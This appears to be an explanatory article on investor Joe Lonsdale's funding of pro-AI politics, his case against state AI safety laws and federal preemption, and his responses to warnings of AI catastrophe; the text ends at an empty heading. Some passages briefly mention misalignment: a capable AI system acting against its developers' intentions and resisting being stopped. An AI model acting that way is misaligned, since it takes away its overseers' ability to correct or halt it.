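# Joe Lonsdale's opposition to AI safety regulation and his funding of pro-AI politics

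## Who is Joe Lonsdale, and what does he expect from AI?

Joe Lonsdale (born in 1982 or 1983) is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, runs the investment firm 8VC and chairs the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank that works on state policy. He argues that state laws on AI safety would hurt startups and give China the lead in AI. He is a named backer of Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees that launched in August 2025.

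A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and is usually very expensive to train. AI safety regulation is law that requires AI developers to test for, report or prevent severe harms from their models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering the most expensive models, would have been such a law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject, so one act of Congress could void AI laws in many states. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

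Lonsdale earned a computer science degree from Stanford in 2004. As a student he edited the *Stanford Review*, a libertarian and conservative student paper that the investor Peter Thiel had co-founded in 1987. He interned at PayPal, which led to a job as an early executive at Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund. In 2004 Lonsdale, Thiel and three others founded Palantir to apply PayPal's fraud-detection methods to intelligence and military data. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor. Lonsdale left in 2009 but kept a stake and an advisory role.

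He later co-founded Addepar, which makes software for wealth managers, and OpenGov, which sells budgeting software to governments. Cox Enterprises bought OpenGov in 2024. He co-founded 8VC in 2015, and it managed about $6 billion by 2023. In November 2020 he announced that he was moving the firm and the Cicero Institute from the San Francisco Bay Area to Austin, Texas, citing California's taxes, public safety and treatment of business. He also co-founded the University of Austin, a private university whose first undergraduates arrived in autumn 2024. In 2024 he gave $1 million to America PAC, the super PAC that Elon Musk supported and that backed Donald Trump's campaign. He also raised money for it, and the *New York Times* counted him among its leaders.

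### Five levels of AI investment

Lonsdale explained how he invests in AI in an interview that the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recorded in Miami on 12 December 2024. He sorts the industry into five levels, starting from the hardware:

1. **Chips.** A new chip company is very expensive and very hard, though perhaps possible for a few gifted engineers.
2. **Data centres.** Many of his wealthy friends invest here. He doubted that all the money would pay off, but welcomed it because it makes computing cheap for him.
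3. **Models.** These are the developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Musk was the only person he would have backed to start a new one.
4. **Software infrastructure.** These companies make the tools with which others deploy AI. He put much of Palantir's work here, along with Ollama, a company he has invested in whose software engineers use to run Llama models.
5. **Services.** These companies use AI to do a whole job for a customer, such as medical billing, freight billing or legal work.

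By the summer of 2025 Lonsdale, in *A Summer of AI in San Francisco*, had added energy supply underneath the chips.

Lonsdale mostly builds services companies because, he said, they face weak competition. The cloud-software companies that he and his friends started in the early 2010s did well, he said, largely because their rivals were selling products from the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who starts a cloud-software company today has to beat those same companies, which now have large revenues, many customers and AI of their own. Software infrastructure startups are threatened by the model developers, who want that business for themselves. A billing startup, by contrast, competes with firms that have worked the same way for decades. His example was a logistics biller in Baton Rouge.

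*The AI Services Wave* (2024), an essay 8VC published six weeks before the interview, explains the financial reasoning. A traditional services firm with a 15% margin sells for about one year's revenue. If an AI services company with a 60% margin spent $100 million on such firms, it would acquire about $100 million of yearly revenue. If it could run that business at its own margin, it would earn about $60 million a year, which would be worth $600 million at ten times earnings. That result depends almost entirely on achieving the higher margin in the acquired business. 8VC acknowledged that many earlier startups of this type had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and failed.

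The strategy also depends on there being limits to what AI can do. 8VC wrote that it was implicitly betting that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would not "figure everything out". If it did, 8VC wrote, "we'll all get rich (or go extinct)". An AI services company does best when models can do much of a job but customers still need a company to finish it.

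### The trillion-dollar estimate

In the Hoover interview, Lonsdale scaled this up to the whole country. He said the US services economy pays about $5 trillion in wages, and about 40% of that, or $2 trillion, goes to areas where "we've already shown we could double the productivity". At double the productivity, the same output takes half the labour, which would save $1 trillion. He thought spreading existing tools would achieve this saving even if AI stopped improving. With better models, he expected savings of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion within ten years.

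The halving is simple arithmetic, but its inputs are assumptions. The $5 trillion is 8VC's own estimate, and in the essay it covers only wages in "AI-exposed job functions", not the whole services economy. In his summer 2025 post, Lonsdale put the exposed part at about $4 trillion and wrote that much of it was still beyond the models of the time. The 40% share is extrapolated from companies 8VC has invested in. This assumes that results from a few startups will carry over to entire trades, and that customers won't buy more services if they get cheaper. Extra demand would keep some of the workers employed.

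His evidence for the doubling was a health-care billing company in his portfolio. He said its margin was about 56% in its latest quarter, against 15% to 25% for most such companies, and concluded that it was two or three times as productive. That somewhat overstates the gain. By his figures, the company spends $44 for every $100 of revenue, while an ordinary biller spends $75 to $85. If both charge the same prices, his company gets about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much from each dollar of cost. That is close to a doubling, and the gain would be larger if the company charges less than its rivals, but the evidence covers only one company in one quarter.

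Accounts of who would keep the trillion dollars vary. Lonsdale told the Miami audience that the change would make America "a lot richer". The 8VC essay describes the same money as wages that companies "could recapture as profit", and says that workers would be free to use their "true skills" once the rote tasks were gone. In his 2025 post, customers pay less while the new companies keep margins several times those of the firms they replace.

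In a note to readers in autumn 2024, Lonsdale wrote that 8VC had put hundreds of millions of dollars into these companies, and that they should significantly increase US productivity growth within the decade. The national figures don't show this yet. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. But the trillion-dollar estimate could be right and still be hard to see in these figures. US output was roughly $29 trillion in 2024, so a saving of $1 trillion spread over ten years would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth if displaced workers found jobs of equal value.

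His later forecast is much bolder. Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism* (2026), a machine-made summary of his interview with the investor Jack Altman, reports his prediction that the typical working-class American will be four or five times wealthier in 30 years "if we allow it". He compared this with a 2.4-fold gain, by his figures, between 1870 and 1900. Even a fourfold gain would require growth of about 4.7% a year for three decades. At 2.1% a year, wealth would not quite double over that period.

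Software companies offer the best sign of faster change in his portfolio. In podcast notes from March, Lonsdale (2026) reported that customers had used Devin, the coding agent made by the 8VC-backed company Cognition, more in the first few months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that Cognition's own engineers no longer write code.

### Weapons

Lonsdale said in 2024 that he had started six billion-dollar companies, and three of them are in defence. He helped start Epirus, whose microwave weapon disables drones in flight. He was also building uncrewed armed ships with Saronic, which planned to make 500 of them in Austin in 2025. He has also backed Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

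Lonsdale thinks the older defence contractors became slow and bureaucratic, and lost talent, after they merged in the 1990s, though he said some still do great things. He said Palantir had to fight for years to sell to the government and sometimes lost to products that cost ten times as much. He compared some current military practice to the cavalry charges of the First World War. He thinks wars now require swarms of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. He claimed the United States could have sent 30,000 small armed vehicles for the price of 30 tanks sent to Ukraine, 21 of which were lost, but he did not show how he reached the 30,000 figure.

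Lonsdale holds free-market views and opposes most industrial policy, but he makes an exception for defence. He told the Hoover Institution audience that the United States needs industrial policy for weapons manufacturing or it will lose any war with China.

Lonsdale holds that a human commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reports his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, where he said that there is always a person in charge of a system who has studied and approved it, and that outsiders judge too easily "in the fog of war". Brock set those remarks beside a strike earlier that year on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which Iranian officials said killed more than 175 children and teachers. A preliminary US military investigation found that US forces were probably responsible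 and pointed to outdated intelligence. In the Altman interview, a few months before the Austin event, Lonsdale had praised the military's use of Palantir with Anthropic's models and spoken of one of the most accurately fought wars, with the fewest civilian deaths.

His name has come up for a senior Pentagon post. When asked about it in Austin, he said that anyone should consider a president's request but that he was focused on his businesses and community.

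### Medicine and the FDA

Lonsdale told Altman that the most useful thing AI could do for Americans was to halve the cost of health care. He described a primary-care practice with one doctor and many nurses, in which AI runs procedures already proven safe. The Cicero Institute is promoting state "sandbox" bills that would make such practices legal. In *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, which introduces a white paper by Caliri and Kennedy, he called AI "the miracle" that solves the problem of health costs and said special interests stood in the way.

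He has also tried to change the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices. In April 2025 he and a team published proposals for the agency, which Marginal Revolution's *A Blueprint for FDA Reform* (2025) called impressive. One proposal would exempt companies from full commercial manufacturing standards in early drug trials. The team said that meeting these standards often adds more than $10 million and up to a year.

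On 7 July 2025, Lonsdale announced in *Engineering Faster Cures at the FDA* that the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit, was raising $4 million to place 15 to 20 engineers, data scientists and product leaders inside the FDA. They would stay on the institute's payroll but sit beside the FDA's reviewers and automate paperwork, under a law that lets outsiders work in federal agencies. He said he would personally pay for one engineer. He argued that China's regulators move twice as fast and that the United States could end up depending on China for its medicines.

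The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, said the claim was "not true". NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* quotes an FDA spokesperson as saying that the agency had "no existing engagements with Abundance Institute". Lonsdale's post describes a fundraising drive and what the engineers could do once they arrived, so the plan may well have been real even if the FDA had not agreed to it. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who favours more AI at the agency, worried that the team would be a "Trojan horse" for damaging the civil service. A current FDA reviewer dismissed the announcement as hype for investors.

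Lonsdale's investors have a stake in FDA decisions. Moore (2025) pointed out in *Billionaire Pharma Investors Fund Privatized 'Strike Team' at the FDA* that 8VC lists dozens of life-science companies, many of which have business before the agency. One of them, Cellino, had recently received a special FDA designation for its manufacturing technology.

### Government

Lonsdale wants federal agencies to use AI, but he has a very low opinion of them. When an audience member in Miami asked whether the government should build AGI, he called the idea a joke. He said the government "is run mostly by idiots" and would waste the money on cronyism. He wants software to help cut regulation, and he thinks every regulation should have to "fight for its life" in a public review every few years.

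Another questioner said she was helping to draft AI guidelines for Miami-Dade County. Lonsdale told her to stop. He said a school could set its own rules, but a county telling families what to do with their children was "authoritarian", and Florida's governor should block it. Minutes earlier he had compared social media and some AI-driven games to drugs and said he did not want his own young children using them, so he was objecting to who makes the rule. He also praised the 50 states as places to experiment and said this was why the federal government "shouldn't do things", which fits awkwardly with his case for federal preemption of state AI laws.

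### What AI rules would do to his holdings

How AI rules affect Lonsdale's investments depends mostly on whom the rules bind. A law like SB 1047 puts duties on the developers of the most expensive models, and few of the companies he talks about develop such models.

| Holding | Business | Likely effect of AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (a small stake) | Trains frontier models | Pays for any testing and reporting duties; gains if those duties keep out new rivals |
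| Ollama | Helps engineers run downloadable models | Loses if liability stops developers from releasing such models |
| Palantir | Deploys AI for governments and companies | Little direct cost from frontier-model laws; loses sales if rules limit military or police use |
| Candid, Loop, Reserv, Tezi, Arcos | Medical billing, freight, insurance claims, recruiting, law | Exempt from duties on model developers, but may pay more for models; directly exposed to rules on AI in hiring, insurance or legal work |
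| Anduril, Saronic | Autonomous weapons | Lose from limits on autonomous weapons; state safety laws matter little |
| 8VC's life-science companies | Drugs and therapies | Gain from faster FDA review |

In Austin, Lonsdale said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, but in the same appearance he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing in Washington "very dangerous". His reason, Brock reported, was that stronger regulation could let a few leading companies shape the rules and entrench their market power. If he is right, the laws he opposes would make his Anthropic shares more valuable.

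## Why does he oppose state AI laws, and what rules would he accept?

The current fight over state AI laws took shape in California in 2024 over SB 1047. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have made developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophes. They would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The think tank AEI counted ten major revisions to the bill, but it kept its core requirements of safety assessments, testing, shutdown mechanisms, certification and incident reports.

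It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. By the estimates AEI gave, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra about 5 × 10^25, so both would have fallen below the threshold. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation.

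Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup had raised $230 million, was among the bill's best-known critics. She argued that it would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported. Other opponents feared that liability would stop developers from releasing models for anyone to download, since developers cannot recall a model once it is downloaded. The bill's defenders replied that critics had got the text wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists four such errors, including which developers the bill covered and how far its "kill switch" duty reached. That duty applied only to models still under the developer's control.

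Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought it covered too little. He warned that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whatever the setting. He wanted a future bill to take into account whether people use AI in high-risk environments, in critical decisions or with sensitive data.

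Lonsdale is not known to have commented publicly on SB 1047. He did not mention it in the Hoover Institution interview ten weeks after the veto, though the interview covered both AI and regulation. Several venture capitalists campaigned loudly against the bill, but their arguments don't show what he thought of it. His recorded objections begin in 2025, and the earliest were to the kind of laws Newsom had asked for.

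### "High-risk" systems

In February 2025 Lonsdale published an op-ed on Fox News against AI bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado. He called them near-identical and complained of "fuzzy concepts" such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk" systems. The bills dealt with AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an insurance policy, and had little to do with catastrophic risks. They put duties on the companies that use such systems as well as those that build them.

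Lonsdale argued that vague terms in state AI laws give regulators wide discretion, which frightens off companies that cannot afford to comply. He cited Friedrich Hayek's point that no central authority can gather all the scattered knowledge needed to run a complex system, and George Stigler's argument that industries tend to capture their regulators. He also predicted that any new agency would hire people who wanted to expand government because, he said, the left had spent years training such people and the right had not. Fraud, defamation and revenge porn are already illegal, he wrote, and states can update their criminal codes to cover synthetic sexual images. He asked for "targeted, minimal interventions — if any at all".

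In the op-ed, Lonsdale also accused the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit, of drafting state bills that copied President Biden's agenda. He wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the group over three fiscal years. The grants are evidence that the group had federal support for work on AI policy, but they don't show that the money paid for drafting state bills.

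One sentence in the op-ed comes close to addressing SB 1047's cost threshold. Lonsdale wrote that even if a bill exempts certain startups, "the compliance drag effectively cements the status ...". He did not explain how a law can hold back a company it exempts. A startup might hesitate to grow past the threshold, or might pay more for models whose developers pass on their costs. But how much that matters depends on how large the costs are, and he gave no figures.

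### The case for preemption

Lonsdale set out his fullest argument a few months later in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*. He urged Congress to pass a provision on state AI laws that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted to add to the "Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's 2025 tax and spending package. Lonsdale said he was generally wary of more power in Washington and had no great faith in the wisdom of Congress, but he thought 50 state systems would be worse.

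He first pointed to the number of AI bills in state legislatures, more than 1,000 within a year. Most proposals die, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 2025. Many of those dealt with matters that Lonsdale would leave to the states anyway, such as sexual deepfakes. He complained more specifically that "dozens" of the bills followed European Union rules that had "all but killed" the sector in Europe. Most duties in the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect when he wrote, so that act can hardly have done the damage. Older European rules on data may have done some of it, but he did not say which rules he meant.

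Lonsdale also argued that Congress's power under Article I of the Constitution to regulate commerce among the states includes the power to create a national market. This argument is strong, because AI services cross state lines and few lawyers doubt that Congress could override most state AI laws. But having that power doesn't give Congress a reason to use it, and until Congress overrides them, the states have more room to regulate than he suggested. He wrote that states "may not generally restrict commerce from other states", but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. A state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike would probably survive on similar grounds.

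His example was the internet of the 1990s. He wrote that the country could not have tolerated a law that kept the internet out of North Dakota while South Dakota had it, and that a liberal federal regime made the United States the leader. The comparison is loose, because most of the bills he opposed would have put conditions on AI rather than banned it. Better examples from that decade are the 1996 law that shielded websites from most liability for what their users post and the 1998 law on children's online privacy. Both override conflicting state law, but Congress also set the rules itself. In 2025 Lonsdale presented the choice as one between a patchwork and "a coherent national standard", but the Cruz provision would have stopped the states from regulating AI without setting a national standard.

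### Who can afford a patchwork?

The essay's main economic argument is that rules meant for large companies protect them from competition. Lonsdale wrote that a startup with a life-saving medical product might not bother to hire lawyers in dozens of states, while Amazon and Google will.

This argument is much stronger against some laws than others. A ten-person medical company does not spend $100 million to train a model, so SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on it, in California or in any state that copied the bill. But a law on "high-risk" uses can reach a small company that sells hiring or insurance software, and if ten states define "high-risk" differently, that company has to study ten definitions. Colorado's 2024 law exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from only some duties. Several of 8VC's companies work in these fields, so Lonsdale's argument here is in line with his financial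 interest.

He went further and claimed that the largest technology companies "are thrilled at the idea of a patchwork", but their conduct doesn't support this. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to back federal preemption. The venture firm a16z, one of the biggest investors in AI, also wants a single national framework. It argues, much as Lonsdale does, that startups cannot keep up with richer rivals and that China gains from American confusion.

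A weaker version of his claim could still be true. A large company can dislike a rule and still suffer less from it than its small competitors do, so the patchwork of state laws could give Google an advantage even while Google lobbies against it. But in that case the lobbying would not be evidence of a scheme, and showing the advantage would require measuring the costs to Google and to its smaller competitors, which Lonsdale has not done.

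By September 2026 he had changed which companies he suspected would benefit from regulation. At the Austin event that Brock covered, he criticised OpenAI and people close to Anthropic for funding outside groups that want stronger regulation, and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Anthropic's record fits this better than Google's, since Anthropic had supported a state safety bill. OpenAI had opposed the same bill two years earlier.

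### Laws on outcomes

Lonsdale would let states make some laws about AI. He wrote that they would keep their criminal and civil codes, and could still prosecute new crimes and let people sue over new harms. His examples were Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets an artist sue over an AI imitation of their voice, and laws against AI-made images of child abuse. In general, he would let "outcome based" laws stand, but he objected to "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI".

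The distinction between punishing harm and regulating methods is useful, and many economists would recognise it, but it is less clear in practice. SB 1047 both required safety plans in advance and made developers answerable for harm. Liability also deters a company only up to what the company is worth. A developer cannot pay for damage far beyond its assets, so supporters of frontier-model laws want some duties to apply before release. Lonsdale's essay does not address that case. His examples are voices, images and crimes, where a court can put a price on the harm or jail the person who did it.

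He also opposes local rules, as when he told a Miami-Dade adviser not to draft AI guidelines. He has claimed that New York wants to ban AI from schools and health care. The RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, requires large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no such ban, so his claim would have to rest on some other bill.

### How the Cruz provision worked

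The House version of the Big Beautiful Bill barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. That created a problem in the Senate, where Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures without a real effect on spending or revenue. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban to apply only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure.

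Lonsdale described this as a "carrot" and called the money "modernization funds", but opponents argued that the wording could also put at risk a state's share of the existing broadband programme, worth about $42 billion. The change to a funding condition also meant that the Senate text relied mainly on Congress's power to spend, rather than on the commerce power that Lonsdale called "the most important fact" in his argument.

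He assured readers that the updated wording did not affect the ELVIS Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed the act, was not satisfied. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the period to five years and widened the exemptions, then withdrew from it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption itself, since many Republicans who favoured some federal rule joined the majority once the provision had no chance of surviving. Yang, a Chinese dissident who writes on US policy, argued that its removal did not end the debate and that Congress should both promote and regulate AI.

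### "China's gonna win"

Lonsdale gives China one sentence in the essay, writing that Beijing would love to see "an AI mess in the United States", and then adds that the case for preemption would hold even without China. He was blunter on television. According to machine-made summaries of a late 2025 interview with the business channel CNBC, he warned that "China's gonna win" while arguing against state regulation.

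That follows only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter relative to their lead, and Chinese developers avoid comparable delays. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, voiced a similar fear in June 2026 in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, saying the country might overreact to a "moral panic" about AI and hand the technology to China. A rule that held up every new model for many months could seriously erode a narrow lead. A duty to publish a safety plan would cause far less delay, because a company can write the plan while the model is training. Lonsdale has not estimated the delay from any particular law.

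California has since provided a small test of the idea that any state safety law at all hands the race to China. After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called a "watered-down" successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Five months later, Sacks still spoke of losing the race to China as a danger, not as something that had happened. This is little evidence about the effects of a stricter law, and chips and talent affect the lead far more than paperwork does, but it doesn't support the idea that any state safety law would lose the race.

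Chinese developers also face regulation. Since 2023, companies have had to file their generative AI models with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, and in many cases pass a security assessment. Those rules mostly serve censorship, but complying with them still takes time. a16z wrote that China is moving fast to "standardize and scale", which is a better argument for one set of rules than for none. Yang thinks uniform standards with credible enforcement would help the United States because other countries would trust its systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, rejects the idea of an AI race and argues that the United States should re-examine its belief that it is in one.

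Lonsdale's argument is plausible for heavy rules that delay a release. For light ones he hasn't made the case. (His further claim that China funds opposition to AI belongs with his answer to those who warn of catastrophe.)

### An "FDA for AI", and what he would accept

In the spring of 2026, pressure for regulation came unexpectedly from the Trump administration. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that Sacks described as "at the level of a cyber weapon". A couple of months after the White House had proposed a light-touch national framework, some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Developers would then need government approval before releasing a model.

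Lonsdale opposed the idea on CNBC in May. That fits his long quarrel with the actual FDA, whose demands on early drug trials he wants to cut. The executive branch also lacked clear authority to make developers submit models for vetting, as the law professor Rozenshtein and his guests discussed on a podcast from the legal publication *Lawfare*. Two of them, Frazier and Ball, had proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" arrangement that would use CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Trump settled on an order under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government.

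According to the same machine-made summaries, Lonsdale accepts two kinds of federal rule: transparency for the largest models and a narrow security review. The transparency rule looks much like a national version of SB 53, California's law. If so, he objects to that law mainly because a state passed it, and he is closer to moderate advocates of AI safety regulation than his language suggests. Nothing in the summaries indicates that he has said whether the government could block the release of a model that fails the security review or only advise its developer. The power to block release would make the review an approval system for that one danger, whereas a developer could ignore advice.

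He also favours the Cicero Institute's health-care "sandbox" bills and regular public reviews of every regulation. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that about 17 states already require such reviews, but that they don't happen because the lawyers are busy and nobody is watching.

The lack of a federal statute turned out to carry a risk that the essay did not account for. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Without fixed rules, officials can still pressure a company, and the company has less to appeal to.

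### Preemption since the Senate vote

Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that the White House saw California's new law, SB 53, as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI laws. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but failed. On 8 December 2025, Lonsdale welcomed in a post an executive order that Trump was planning on state AI laws. Trump signed it three days later.

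The order said that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states, much as the Cruz provision would have done. But only a court or an act of Congress, not a president's order, can displace a state law, so SB 53 and similar laws stayed in force unless a judge ruled otherwise.

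Congress had still not settled the matter by early December 2026. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the federal government was handling frontier AI with workarounds and laws written for other industries. They want Congress to create an expert agency, which is close to the opposite of what Lonsdale asked for. In the view of Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Congress that takes office in January 2027 is inclined toward heavier AI regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and could veto its bills. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees room for a modest law between the two. In any such deal, Congress would have to decide whether states keep their own safety laws, and the Democrats who will control both houses have little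 reason to give those up without a federal standard in return.

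## How does he answer warnings of AI catastrophe?

Supporters of laws like SB 1047 worry about misuse, such as someone using a powerful model to build a weapon or attack a power grid. Many also worry about misalignment, where a capable system may act against its developers' intentions and they may be unable to stop it. Lonsdale has said a good deal about misuse, especially by governments, but very little in public about misalignment. When he replies to people who warn of catastrophe, he mostly talks about their motives, their backers and the power their proposals would give the state.

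### "Doomers"

On his podcast *American Optimist*, Lonsdale took sides early against "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. In *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*, he introduced a 2023 conversation about what "AI doomsayers" get wrong. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, challenged common assumptions about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A later guest, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, helped start "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale presented e/acc as a counter to "doomer movements that sow distrust of technology" and wrote that it "resonates with us". He added that the episode would also present the best case against e/acc.

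On his show, "doomer" also seems to cover people with quite different worries. In *Jacob Helberg on Pax Silica*, Lonsdale lists a segment in which Helberg, a State Department official, "responds to AI doomers & skeptics". Helberg's reply seems to have been about jobs. He said the personal computer displaced 3.5 million jobs and created 19 million. That may reassure someone who fears unemployment, but it has no bearing on whether people can keep control of a very capable AI system.

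The same thing happens in *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, a 2026 interview with the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. The interviewer, Bair, asked Lonsdale mainly about public distrust, surveillance, the cost of living and data centres. Lonsdale sympathized with some of the distrust. He said it was normal to be anxious, that the right was correct not to trust technology platforms that had censored people, and that he understood the left's suspicion of big companies. His harsh words were for populists who want nothing to do with AI. He called their position a "low IQ, lowbrow rejection of everything" and argued that it would backfire, because governments will eventually use AI anyway and nobody will have built any protections. This is a reasonable argument against rejecting AI outright, but not against SB 1047, which would not have banned any model.

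Lonsdale has said little about effective altruism by name. The movement aims to do the most good with given resources, and many of its members and donors work on AI risk. Lonsdale's friend Peter Thiel has been much more direct. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the movement's forum, quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and "an effective altruist". Lonsdale's long essay on Thiel's Antichrist theory does not mention effective altruists.

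### The Antichrist essay

In Christian scripture, the Antichrist is a figure who sets himself up in God's place before the end of the world. Thiel gave private lectures on the subject, some of them at the University of Austin. Lonsdale defended the lectures and offered his own reading in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* (December 2025).

Thiel thinks that people's default answer to existential risks, such as those from AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons, is world government. He argues that a would-be tyrant could therefore come to power by talking about Armageddon "nonstop" and offering to regulate whatever might cause it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summed up Thiel's Antichrist as "a tech and climate regulator".

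Lonsdale then turned to the *katechon*, the apostle Paul's Greek word for whatever holds the Antichrist back. He warned that a restrainer can turn into the tyranny it was meant to prevent. His example was a "safetyism" that promises to save people from AI. Critics use that word for putting safety above every other value. He took from Thiel the idea that even the United States could turn into such a tyranny if it became the centre of a uniform world order.

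In the essay, Lonsdale doesn't deny the dangers. He wrote that the task was to confront them "head-on" while resisting the claim that only a planetary regime can save humanity. But he did not say how to confront the danger from AI. A tyrant could exploit a real threat as easily as an imaginary one, so Lonsdale's argument can't show how large that danger is.

The argument is stronger against some policies than others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of large stocks of AI chips. Enforcing that would take intrusive powers across many countries, and it is fair to ask who would hold them and whether they would ever give them up. The publishing and reporting duties in California's SB 53 create no such powers. Sam Havelock, a former Navy SEAL, commented under the essay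 that he thought the Book of Revelation's warning about a false god fitted artificial general intelligence itself.

### The dangers he accepts

Lonsdale told Bair that AI is "a potentially authoritarian technology in the wrong hands". He found it terrifying that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to watch and track China's whole population. He also wanted protection against the American government, and asked for transparency, "watching the watchers" and audits that officials "cannot get out of". He did not say who would carry out the audits or what would happen to an agency that failed one. The auditors would examine systems supplied by Palantir, among others, so his demand could work against his own interests.

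Lonsdale also takes hacking seriously. In *AI Hackers Are Here; Cybersecurity Legend Kevin Mandia Is Building the Answer*, he introduced a conversation with Mandia about the AI threats that had brought him back to work. Mandia founded Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought for more than $5 billion. Lonsdale has granted that models skilled at hacking could reach America's adversaries, which helps explain why he would accept a narrow federal security review.

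Lonsdale worries most about hostile governments and movements. According to Shortform's *If China Takes Taiwan, AI Sets Back 10 Years* (2026), a machine-made summary of his interview with the podcaster Shawn Ryan, he named communists and radical Islamists as the two main enemies to stop. He also warned that Chinese control of Taiwan's chip industry would badly set back AI development. The summary says that AI capability is doubling every few months, a pace that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects to last several years. So Lonsdale is calm about AI catastrophe even though he expects very capable systems soon, and he worries more about losing the lead in AI than about the systems themselves.

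Lonsdale has less confidence in the people building AI. In the Daily Wire interview he spoke of "very unsympathetic characters in charge of the AI labs" who talk excitedly about how everything will change. He said they were not rooted in traditional systems, and that although he is Jewish he has great respect for Christianity. He had made a similar complaint in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, an episode with Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute. He said many people building AI had no grounding in the principles of Western civilisation, and that the wrong ideas could lead to an "authoritarian, dystopian future". The episode included a proposal to train "philosopher builders".

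Better values among developers would help if the main danger were that developers want the wrong things. Researchers who study misalignment doubt that developers can reliably give a system their own values. Even a well-read, public-spirited engineer could train a model that behaves in ways the engineer didn't intend.

### Does China pay for the fear?

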